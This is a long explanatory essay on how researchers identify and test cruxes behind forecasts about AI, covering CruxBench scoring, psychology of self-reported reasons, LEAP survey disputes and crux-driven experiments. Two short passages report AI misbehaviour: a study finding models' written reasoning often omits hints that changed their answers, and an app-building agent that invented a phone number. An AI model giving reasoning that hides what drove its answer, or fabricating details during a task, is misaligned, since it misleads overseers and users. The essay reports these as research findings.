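The logarithms are base 2, so the unit is the bit. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the price doesn't move and positive otherwise.

Calculating VOI for a crux requires the forecast if the answer is yes, the forecast if it is no, and the probability of each answer. The market shows only how the price moved after the answer that occurred. Suppose the market puts an outcome at 20%, and a crux has a 10% chance of a yes, which would raise the price to 65%, while a no would lower it to 15%. The score is 0.688 bits after a yes and 0.012 bits after a no. The probability-weighted average is 0.1 × 0.688 + 0.9 × 0.012 = 0.080 bits, which equals the crux's VOI.

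The observed score for this one crux will therefore be almost nine times too high after a yes, and less than a sixth of the true value after a no. But with 1,000 cruxes like it, about 100 will get a yes and 900 a no, so the average score will be close to 0.080. The real cruxes all differ, but the errors still cancel out in the average because each answer turns up as often as its probability implies. CruxBench can estimate how informative a model's cruxes are on average, but can't reliably pick out the best one.

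The fall in entropy has the same average but is harder to interpret case by case. In the example, a yes moves the market from 20% to 65%, which is closer to even odds, so the fall in entropy is −0.21 bits even though the answer was informative. Dai and colleagues prefer their score partly because it is never negative and partly because it was less noisy in about two-thirds of their simulations.

Both calculations assume that the price before the answer is a correct average of the prices that might follow it, which held closely in the data. They also assume that the answer caused the price change, which is harder to defend because other news may arrive within the same two days.

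### What CruxBench found

| Source of cruxes | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B | 0.012 each |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 each |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 |
| Random moment in the window | 0.007 |
| Best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 |

Only the top three models did significantly better than picking a moment at random. The margin is small in practical terms. The price moved an average of 2.7 percentage points around the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, versus 1.9 points at random moments. The hindsight figure is eight times the best model's score, but it isn't a realistic target because many large price movements come from events that no one could have predicted.

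Scores correlated at 0.90 with an index of general ability that combines more than 50 benchmarks, but the correlation was calculated from only eight averages with wide margins of error. Claude Opus 4.6's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.009 to 0.023, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0.005 to 0.013. The correlation is good evidence that stronger models tend to propose more informative cruxes, but weak evidence for the models' exact order.

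The researchers also tested whether the cruxes help other forecasters. Three models forecast each market question from the news alone, then again after learning a crux and its eventual answer. With Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. Cruxes from all eight models improved the forecasts, and those from higher-scoring models tended to help more (a correlation of 0.65). GPT-5.4 was an exception, with only a modest gain. The researchers think this is because many of its cruxes were about public announcements, which can move a market without revealing much about the final outcome. The test deliberately gives forecasters a fact from the future, so it measures how useful the answer is, not how well anyone could have forecast at the time.

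Across all models in the study, the crux's answer was yes in 32.4% of cases where the market question resolved yes and in 29.5% where it resolved no, a difference that isn't statistically significant. This measure probably understates how informative the cruxes are, because it counts a crux as informative only if a yes on the crux goes with a yes on the market question. An informative crux that points the other way, such as whether a pop group will appeal against a court ruling that keeps it from performing independently, reduces the difference.

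### Timing and wording

In October 2025, thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, and traders on a prediction market bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed as a crux whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. When police arrested two suspects, the market price rose from about 24% to 43%, and Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later, after the price had already adjusted, so DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits.

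Dai and colleagues conclude that a good crux needs the right criterion as well as the right event, which is true if the aim is to find out as early as possible. But someone who learned on the day of the theft that a suspect would be charged within weeks would have learned about as much as someone who learned of an arrest. CruxBench starts from the price just before the answer arrives, whereas FRI's VOI starts from what the forecaster believes today. CruxBench therefore undervalues any crux whose answer becomes clear gradually. Many cruxes about AI fit this description, including those about benchmark scores, company revenue and the share of taxi rides in driverless cars.

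The Louvre example also shows a risk of clustering. Its two cruxes are so similar that most people would probably merge them, yet they resolved at different times. Among very similar pairs in which both cruxes included a number, the numbers differed in 84% of pairs. Researchers can merge paraphrases to see what a dispute is about, but they need to choose one exact wording before asking anyone for a forecast.

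### Disagreement and informativeness

Reber and colleagues look for questions on which forecasts disagree, while Dai and colleagues look for questions whose answers would move beliefs. A question can easily meet one criterion without meeting the other. Two rollouts may contradict each other about a turnover count even though the correct count would change neither one's pick. Conversely, every forecaster on a panel might give some alarming demonstration a 20% chance and expect to double their estimate of AI risk if it happened. Comparing their rationales would never turn up this question, though it would be highly informative for all of them, because they agree about it.

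The failure of predicted cruxes in the basketball study doesn't show that those cruxes were uninformative. Every crux in CruxBench was also predicted in advance, and the best models' cruxes beat random timing. But success on CruxBench doesn't show that a model can tell where forecasters disagree.

Neither study measures VOD, which is how much a disagreement is expected to narrow. Comparing rationales can find a disputed premise without showing that settling it would bring the forecasts together. A market price combines everyone's bets, so it may hardly move even when an answer makes half the traders more confident and the other half less confident.

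### Rationales written by people

No published study appears to have tested pairwise extraction on human forecasts about AI. Reber and colleagues' closest demonstration used 30 forecasts, written by Claude Opus 5.5, of whether the price of using top AI models would halve by the end of 2027. Comparing all 435 pairs produced 86 distinct cruxes.

The nearest evidence on texts written by people comes from *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026). They gave 14 open-weight models pairs of peer reviews or news articles and asked for every conflicting pair of statements. The best model had an F1 score of 48.6%. The same model scored 87% when given two statements and asked whether they conflicted. Models are therefore much better at recognising a contradiction than at finding one in full texts. Language models produced most of the reference answers, though people checked a sample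 and largely agreed. Short rationales should help because there is less text to search. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) reports that most models became slightly less accurate as the conflicting passages grew longer.

Unstated views are a bigger problem. The average pair of texts in Hossain and Karmaker's data contained about two conflicts and 39 statements with no counterpart in the other text. Expert rationales in LEAP average 92 words, so they will also leave most points unmentioned. The basketball prompt requires at least one crux whenever two texts rely on different facts. With short human rationales, that rule would lead the model to invent an opposing view for someone who never expressed one. The prompt should allow "no stated view" as an answer.

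*Finding cruxes in T3C* describes a prototype for Talk to the City, a tool that summarises what many people have written, and applies it to essays about AI. For each topic, a language model writes a statement meant to split the essayists as evenly as possible, then sorts them into those who would agree and those who would disagree. It also records missing opinions. The model attributed to the researcher Katja Grace the view that working on AI capabilities is crucial for learning about alignment, but the sentence came from a list of other people's opinions that her essay discusses. A model could make the same mistake with forecasters who describe the opposing case before rejecting it.

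The basketball prompt would exclude some of the most important disagreements about AI, because it accepts only claims about the world as cruxes and rules out differences in "reasoning methodology". LEAP's experts, for example, disagreed about what it means for AI to "substantially assist" with a proof, and FRI suspects that sceptics and concerned forecasters differ mainly in how far they trust long theoretical arguments. Researchers would need separate prompts to identify how each forecaster reads the question and which kinds of evidence they accept. Grading the remaining contradictions would also help. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) does this for peer reviews, scoring the strength of each contradiction from one to three and then screening out false ones.

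People also start from different evidence. In the basketball study, every rollout used the same small set of reports, so the researchers knew what information each one had. They rarely know what information people had, including the low forecasters who left out DeepMind's remark. They could find out by giving everyone the same background material and asking for a comment on each item, but this would make the forecasts somewhat less independent.

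Researchers can run a model on the same question 30 times to see which beliefs vary, but they usually have only one text from each person, so they can't tell a settled belief from something that happened to come to mind that day. Counting the pairs of people in which a crux appears doesn't solve this. If k of n people take one side and the rest take the other, the crux appears in k × (n − k) pairs. An even split among 20 people therefore appears in 100 of their 190 pairs. But if 14 of them don't mention the subject and the other six split four to two, the crux appears in only eight pairs. One person's eccentric view appears in 19 pairs if the other 19 people explicitly reject it. The extracted list is therefore best used as a questionnaire that asks everyone where they stand on each item.

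Computing time also becomes a constraint when there are many rationales. If all 277 experts who answered LEAP's Millennium Prize question wrote one, there would be 38,226 pairs of rationales to compare. At the basketball study's estimated prices, the comparisons would cost less than $100. But at 4.5 cruxes per pair, they would produce about 170,000 cruxes, and scoring every pair of cruxes with the reranker would take more than 200,000 hours on a single graphics processor. Extracting six cruxes from each rationale separately would reduce the scoring time to about 22 hours. Another option is to compare only a sample of high forecasters with a sample of low ones.

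CruxBench's method is harder to transfer because it needs an active market and ultimate questions that resolve soon. It also skips periods when the price stays within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%, which would exclude a market where the price of AI catastrophe stayed at 2%. A standing panel could partly replace the market. Researchers would ask its members for long-run forecasts shortly before and after each near-term question resolves, then apply the same formula to each person's forecasts. Unlike a market price, these forecasts would show whether the high and low forecasters had moved closer together. But because researchers would observe only one answer per crux, they could still measure only how informative the whole list is and couldn't tell which crux matters most.

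## Whether written reasons show what drives a forecast

Coding, argument graphs, cognitive maps and pairwise comparison all assume that the reasons forecasters write down are the ones that determined their forecasts. The assumption fails if forecasters don't know their own reasons, or if they know them but write something else. Psychologists have studied the first problem since the 1970s, mostly with judgments much simpler than a forecast about AI.

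### Reports of one's own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. They proposed that people explain a choice by picking a plausible cause, not by remembering how they made it. In one demonstration, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

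Another of their examples is closer to forecasting. Sixty students guessed how the average student had behaved in three experiments, some of them after learning how one randomly chosen person had behaved. This information strongly affected the guesses about some experiments and had no effect on others, but the students reported relying on it to the same moderate degree every time.

A third study tested whether people know more about their own reasons than an outsider could guess. Participants read a job application in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the application guessed how such facts would affect their own ratings of someone. The table shows the correlations:

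| Rating | Participants' reports and the real effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy for clients | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Likeability | −.31 | .89 |

Participants and observers were both right about what influenced the ratings of intelligence, where it is common knowledge that grades matter. Both groups were wrong about the other ratings, in much the same way. If forecasters are like this, their rationales show what people think ought to influence a forecast.

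The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each correlation compares only five facts, so when the figure is .11, the true value could be almost anything from strongly negative to strongly positive. Critics later objected to the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of this study found clear evidence that participants had access to their mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that they had mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

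### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no research programme was continuing this work, despite its fame, although they had started one themselves. In their 2005 experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the photograph. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to show them the face they had rejected. Participants pointed out the swap only 13% of the time, and otherwise usually gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

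Many participants in choice blindness experiments may have noticed the swaps. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports a computerised version in which 41 people chose between photographs and were each shown the wrong one eight times. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Once they knew about the manipulation, they identified about five in six of the swaps they had let pass, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened during swaps they didn't mention. Ten participants never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had explained choices they hadn't made.

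*Stranger than Fiction* defines confabulation as answering a question without knowing the answer and with no intention to deceive. By that definition these eight people were not confabulating, because they knew the choice wasn't theirs and gave reasons because someone had asked for them. This is reassuring about introspection but not about rationale mining, since a forecaster who faces an empty box marked "rationale" might also give reasons they know did not drive the forecast.

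People probably invent reasons more often on some questions than on others. *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) links invented reasons to decisions based on little evidence. If that holds for forecasts, the least trustworthy rationales will be those for questions people have barely thought about, such as the 33 questions on which FRI's adversarial collaborators spent ten minutes or less.

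### Stated and inferred weights

Judgment analysis, also called policy capturing, compares what people say matters to them with what their decisions imply. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe it as a way to bring out the consistent policy behind a person's inconsistent judgments. Researchers show someone many cases that differ in known respects, record a judgment on each, and use regression to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. They then ask the person how much weight they think they gave each one.

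Nisbett and Wilson discuss Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review of such studies, which mostly covered clinical psychologists diagnosing patients and stockbrokers assessing shares. Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies between the stated and inferred weights. But almost all also found some correspondence, which Nisbett and Wilson attribute to training. A stockbroker who has learned that earnings matter can correctly report relying on them without introspection. Superforecasters may likewise be able to report using base rates without introspection, since they know that good forecasters are supposed to use them.

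More recent results are more encouraging. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), participants repeatedly chose between two homes to rent or two films, using a table of attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between these reported weights and those inferred from their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 with films. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average prediction was 0.44.

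About half the participants in the home experiments relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers also repeated the comparison with observers, this time showing them every choice a participant had made and offering a bonus for inferring the weights accurately. The observers still averaged only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. People therefore knew something about their own choices that a well-informed outsider couldn't work out.

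It is less clear how far this carries over to forecasting. A table of attributes shows people what they might be weighing, whereas a forecaster has a loosely defined body of evidence and makes each forecast once. Participants were also worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Only 35–47% correctly identified the combination of shortcuts that best fitted their choices, compared with 17% expected from guessing. For forecasts of AI risk, the method of combination may matter more than the weights, because sceptics multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for disaster, while concerned forecasters multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for safety. The accuracy of participants' reports also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the questionnaires or tests the researchers tried could identify the people with good insight.

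Researchers could apply judgment analysis to AI forecasts. They might give each forecaster 40 short descriptions of the world in 2028, varying investment, regulation and benchmark scores, and ask for a probability each time. Suppose a forecaster's rationale is all about regulation, but their forecasts change by three percentage points when regulation changes and by 20 when investment does (these numbers are invented). The rationale would then be a poor guide to what drives their forecasts. Researchers should estimate each factor's weight separately for each person, because an average can hide that a few people find a factor decisive while everyone else ignores it. *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* (2026) examines how such differences affect conclusions about groups of voters.

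### When verbal reports are informative

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied to Nisbett and Wilson with a theory of when to believe what people say about their own thinking. We can report what we were paying attention to because it was in short-term memory. If a researcher asks about something we never attended to, we have to infer the answer and may get it wrong. The shoppers paid no attention to the position of the stockings, so they had no memory of it to report.

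Their theory treats what people report while thinking about a particular task, or straight afterwards, as more reliable than their answers to general questions about how they usually work. Specific reports are also better evidence than general ones. It proves little if someone says they solved a problem by breaking it into smaller goals. But if they name those goals, and the goals fit the other evidence about how they solved it, it is hard to explain how they could have named them without remembering them.

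Mayland's forecasts for driverless taxis pass this test, because anyone can reproduce them from the starting figure and growth rate in the rationale. "Regulators are slow, so I'm at 5%" fails, because the same reason could accompany 2% or 15%. Even a reproducible calculation doesn't prove what drove the forecast, since a forecaster can start with a number that feels right and choose a growth rate to match. But it does narrow down the possible explanations, and coders could record which rationales contain enough to reconstruct the forecast.

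The theory also implies that asking for reasons can change the forecast. According to Ericsson and Simon, thinking aloud doesn't change people's thoughts unless the instructions call for information they wouldn't otherwise have attended to. A request to justify a number often calls for such information. FRI could measure the effect by asking a random half of a panel for forecasts without reasons.

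### Reasons left out and reasons written for an audience

Forecasters who know their reasons may leave out the ones that seem obvious. Suppose 80% of low forecasters and 20% of high forecasters think that current AI can't produce new ideas. The low forecasters think this is obvious, so only a quarter of those who believe it write it down. The high forecasters who believe it feel they have to address it, so three-quarters of them mention it. Someone who coded the rationales without error would then find the reason in 20% of low rationales and 15% of high ones, a gap of 5 percentage points when the gap in belief is 60.

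When people explain their judgements, they are especially likely to leave out things that didn't happen. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that we often infer that someone dislikes us from a lack of friendly behaviour, but cite something the person did as our reason. Similarly, a forecaster may be sceptical mainly because no AI has yet caused a disaster, but write about the weaknesses of a recent paper. Asking every forecaster about every reason on the list would recover many of the omitted reasons, although people may then agree with reasons they had never considered.

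Prizes and readers also affect what forecasters write. The XPT rewarded persuasive rationales, and LEAP once offered $200 for naming a limitation of AI that few others would mention. Both encourage forecasters to give reasons other than their main one. Researchers could measure this effect by offering the prize to a random half of the panel. If the two halves give different reasons but the same forecasts, the prize explains the difference in their rationales, rather than their beliefs about AI.

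Delay makes written reasons a worse guide to what drove a forecast. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time, as people forget what influenced them. At least one XPT participant forgot this while waiting for feedback.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

Even an honest and complete rationale can mislead if its author was answering a different question. LEAP's experts disagreed over what it means for AI to "substantially assist" with a proof, but a question about the general speed of AI progress caused more trouble. Murphy and colleagues first reported a 23% probability of rapid progress by 2030, but that figure was the experts' average forecast of the share of LEAP panellists who would choose FRI's description of rapid progress over its "slow" and "moderate" ones.

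Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Bouchard compared the survey question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The true figure will be close to zero or 100%, so someone who thinks an eruption is 49% likely might reasonably answer zero. By early December 2025, FRI had reworded the result to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose rapid progress.

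The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, found that FRI had mixed up three questions. FRI asked forecasters what share of the panel would vote for "rapid", but referred in a footnote to the probability that the panel would favour "rapid", and in the main text to the probability of rapid progress itself. These can have quite different answers. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. FRI scores answers by squared error, so the forecaster's best answer is the average, 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. If FRI scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%.

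Few people are likely to have done this calculation in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. FRI's Ezra Karger defended the format, arguing that FRI can score it in 2030 and that a panel's verdict is more trustworthy than one stubborn individual's. He also thought the problem had little effect on the report's main findings. These are fair reasons to ask the question, but they don't help readers interpret the answers. As titotal points out, one person might say 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not, and another because they expect the panel to vote at random. The suggested remedy is to ask for the probability of rapid progress directly and ask about the panel separately.

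The descriptions caused a further disagreement. Bouchard thought that AI had less than one chance in a thousand of reaching even the "slow" scenario by 2030. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that some panellists thought it had already happened. Bouchard and those panellists disagreed about what AI could do in 2025, which a reader would not guess from a list of reasons for expecting fast or slow progress.

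The format of a question can change a forecast more than any reason does. Bouchard's post cites a 2023 FRI survey about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, and one in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, a 750,000-fold difference. Murphy attributes the gap to the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities, not to wording in general. Either way, respondents probably wouldn't mention the question's format in their rationales.

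### How much of a forecast the text conveys

A study of intelligence reports measured how well readers can recover a forecast from prose. The researchers took 99 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "moderate confidence" in 41 reports, and turned each into a forecasting question, nearly always a yes-or-no one. Five other experienced analysts gave their own probabilities before and after reading the reports, and also estimated the probabilities that the reports implied.

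At least two readers estimated the probability that the report implied for 83 of the questions. On 22 of them, the estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more, the gap between 20% and 70%. Readers also tended to interpret the report in line with their own opinions. A reader's own forecast and interpretation were on the same side of the average interpretation 61% of the time, compared with 50% if opinions had no influence.

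Some of this spread comes from the questions, which could specify details the report never discussed. A report might warn of "widespread fighting", while the question asked about at least 100 deaths within a week. The researchers also didn't have the report authors' probabilities, so they could measure how far readers agreed with each other, but not whether the readers were right about what the authors believed.

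Forecast rationales come with a number, but someone who builds a crux map still has to guess how much each reason contributed to it. Phrases like "a serious obstacle" are no more precise than "moderate confidence". The readers' bias is another reason to hide forecasts from coders, and perhaps to ask coders for their own views first.

The reports did convey something useful besides the probabilities. In 37 cases, readers moved their own forecasts away from the probability they thought the report implied, and 32 of those changes made the forecast more accurate. For example, one reader started at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and went down to 25%. These cases are a small part of the data, and reading the reports didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. Still, they suggest that a rationale can be valuable even if it is a poor record of why its author chose a number, because readers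 can learn from the analysis while rejecting the conclusion.

### Cause, consequence or badge

Suppose coders find that 40% of high forecasters and 20% of low forecasters cite DeepMind's remark that it was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem. There are three simple explanations:

- The remark is a cause. People heard it and raised their forecasts.
- The remark is a consequence. People who were already optimistic found it more believable, or looked for it to support their number.
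- The remark is a badge. People who work in AI hear such remarks more often and also give higher forecasts, for unrelated reasons.

Only a cause can be a crux, but all three produce the same percentages. They can also be true together, and more rationales or better coding won't separate them. Four kinds of test could help, and the table shows what each explanation predicts:

| Test | Cause | Consequence | Badge |
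|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts | Depend on whether the reason is true | Hardly depend on it | Hardly depend on it |
| Giving the information to a random half | Forecasts move | Forecasts hardly move | Forecasts hardly move |
| Forecasting again after the crux resolves | People who gave the reason move most | No extra movement | No extra movement within the same group |
| Predicting unseen forecasts from reasons | Works | Works | Works only until the model knows each person's group |

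Conditional forecasts, which FRI collected in its adversarial collaboration, are the easiest test. Researchers should ask for them before the rationale, because someone who has just written at length about regulation will find it awkward to say that regulation makes no difference. But a conditional forecast is also a report about what would influence the forecaster, so it may be wrong for the same reasons as a rationale. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students read an upsetting scene from a novel, with or without certain passages. Students who hadn't seen the passages predicted that including them would have made the scene more moving, and those who had seen them mostly agreed, but the passages had no detectable effect.

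Randomised information avoids this problem by measuring what forecasters do. Andre and colleagues used it to show that some explanations of inflation change people's expectations and others don't. For the Millennium Prize question, researchers could tell a random half of the panel about DeepMind's remark and compare the forecasts. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

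Suppose forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 points and a remark raises them by five points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% threshold, an experiment would need about 390 people in each group, and LEAP has only 339 experts. If everyone forecasts before and after the remark, and the changes have a standard deviation of ten points, about 63 people in each group would be enough.

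The same method can test whether forecasts shape the reasons people give. Researchers could show a random half of the panel a high forecast from an earlier respondent and the other half a low one, as in the experiment with the students' guesses. If people who saw the high number then cite more optimistic reasons, at least some of the reasons follow from the forecast. Randomisation works less well for beliefs that researchers can't assign, such as trust in long theoretical arguments.

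When people forecast the same questions repeatedly, researchers can test their written reasons by checking how their forecasts change after news. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026 settled one dispute about AI's mathematical ability. Before it, some people with low forecasts had written that AI lacked the necessary creativity, and others had cited the prize's waiting period. If doubts about creativity were driving the first group's forecasts, that group should have raised its forecasts for other hard mathematics much more than the second group did. Suppose the first group went from 20% to 40% while the second went from 20% to 26%. The extra 14 points would be good evidence that the belief about creativity had kept the first group's forecasts low. The researchers would need to have coded the reasons before the news, since afterwards it's easy to see which ones should have mattered.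 They should also compare people with similar starting forecasts, because someone at 5% has more room to move up than someone at 60%.

Prediction is the easiest test to run on existing text. Researchers fit a model that predicts forecasts from coded reasons, then try it on people whose data they didn't use. They should first remove phrases such as "very unlikely", which reveal the forecast. Accurate predictions wouldn't prove that the reasons are causes, but poor ones would mean that the coded reasons leave out most of what determines the forecast. The graphs that Andre and colleagues made from households' explanations predicted only about 10% of the variation in inflation forecasts. A stricter test would check whether the reasons improve on a prediction from each person's profession and answers to other questions. It could also include a version of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers,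 in which colleagues guess a forecaster's reasons from the number alone. If they guess most of them, researchers learn little about that particular forecaster from the rationale.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model's written reasoning can also differ from what produced its answer, but this is easier to measure because researchers can change one input and rerun the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models may do better or worse.

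Reber and colleagues found in 2026 that models predict their own cruxes only slightly better than they predict another model's. This resembles the comparison with observers, but the models made their predictions in advance, and a model may describe its reasoning better after writing it out.

Anyone who uses rollouts to find cruxes can test those cruxes by changing the information given to the model. In the basketball study, for example, researchers could correct a disputed turnover figure in the scouting report, run each forecast again several times, and see whether the probability changes by more than it does between runs with the same report. This would show which facts affect the model's forecasts, but researchers would still have to test human forecasters to find out whether the same facts affect theirs.

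## What lists and maps of cruxes have changed in practice

A citation is the weakest evidence that someone has used a list or map of cruxes. Stronger evidence would be a survey or experiment that takes its question from the list, then a forecast that changes because of it, and finally a decision, such as a grant, a law or a delayed product. Disputed beliefs about AI have clearly shaped research, but it is much harder to find a forecast that changed because of a crux list, and no public document seems to show such a list changing a decision by a government, a funder or an AI company.

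### From cruxes to surveys and experiments

Rosenberg and colleagues published the best-documented list after FRI's adversarial collaboration. The list's strongest convergent crux was AI self-replication, with METR as the likely evaluator. METR and FRI ran a survey together in 2025, but it was about the automation of AI research. METR (2025) presents the survey as a way to learn what test results imply and doesn't mention the earlier list. FRI's experience with conditional forecasts probably influenced the survey's method, but the questions seem to have come from elsewhere.

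Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029. For this to happen, "effective compute" would have to grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute treats better algorithms as extra computing power. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. The median forecasts were:

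| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% | 12 |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% | 2.5 |

METR concludes that seeing AI compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement. That holds if AI proves able to compete, but a value of discrimination also depends on what people would forecast if it didn't, and METR doesn't give those forecasts. Nearly all the change is also in one group's forecasts. The experts' median rises by half a point, so as a group they would learn little. Neither group thought it would learn much from a superhuman score on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many participants already expected one by 2027. These findings are useful for deciding which test to build next, although they come from only 18 people.

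The same survey found a disagreement that no result about research would settle. Experts and superforecasters estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a COVID-level disaster and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year. The experts' medians were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. The rationales suggest this is partly because experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while superforecasters were split on this and doubted that even general intelligence would change energy use so fast. METR wants to understand this disagreement before it runs a larger survey, so the rationales have at least shaped a research plan.

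The clearest case of a crux becoming an experiment is CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues introduced in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. The project has 17 researchers with differing expectations about AI test it on long, messy tasks. In the first test, an AI agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. The agent asked for help unnecessarily once and invented a phone number. The team warned Apple about automated spam four weeks before publishing.

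A later CRUX study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), starts from the observation that forecasts of explosive progress depend on agents automating AI research. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the graders firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew the subject better than ordinary reviewers would but already had their own answers in mind. Still, the study tests a premise that people on both sides consider important.

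The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar when it designed LEAP's fourth wave. It says the questions were meant to draw out forecasts about whether AI will speed up its own development. In both cases the researchers took the crux from a well-known public argument, so they didn't need to mine rationales to find it.

The hand-built maps, from Cottier and Shah's diagram to MTAIR, have mostly led to other maps. No public document appears to trace a survey question, an evaluation or a grant to any of them. Open Philanthropy funded FRI's adversarial collaboration, which shows that it wanted a list of cruxes but not that it used the list.

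### Forecasts after the first results

Some of the XPT's short-run questions now have answers, and they favour the experts on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned in 2022 to what actually happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
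| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Suppose someone began with even odds between the two groups' views of AI progress. If the four results were independent, that person should multiply their ratios and favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the results are far from independent, since one underlying belief about language models could account for all four. A single result supports odds of only 2 to 1 up to 4 to 1, so the right odds are somewhere between those and 65 to 1.

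In the survey after the tournament, assuming artificial general intelligence by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median probability of extinction only to 1%. So even a superforecaster who became certain of rapid progress would probably still give a much lower forecast for 2100 than the experts. FRI's scoring doesn't show whether any superforecasters changed their forecasts, because it compares the short-run results with the risk estimates that people gave in 2022.

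The scores also give reason for caution about mining individual rationales. Even with their reasoning, individual forecasters did not beat a program that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. FRI attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the program that extended the trend.

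LEAP provides better evidence of changing beliefs because it asked the same people the same question twice. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 includes agriculture. In the nine months to spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 without any organised debate.

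About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point. One point is the distance between credit cards and electricity, so people could stay within it and still change their forecasts considerably. We can't tell whether people's cruxes explain the changes, because FRI hadn't asked them in advance how particular events would change their answers.

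The eighth wave also contained a natural experiment. METR measures the length, in hours of human expert time, of the longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. FRI could have asked the same people for their long-run forecasts again a week later.

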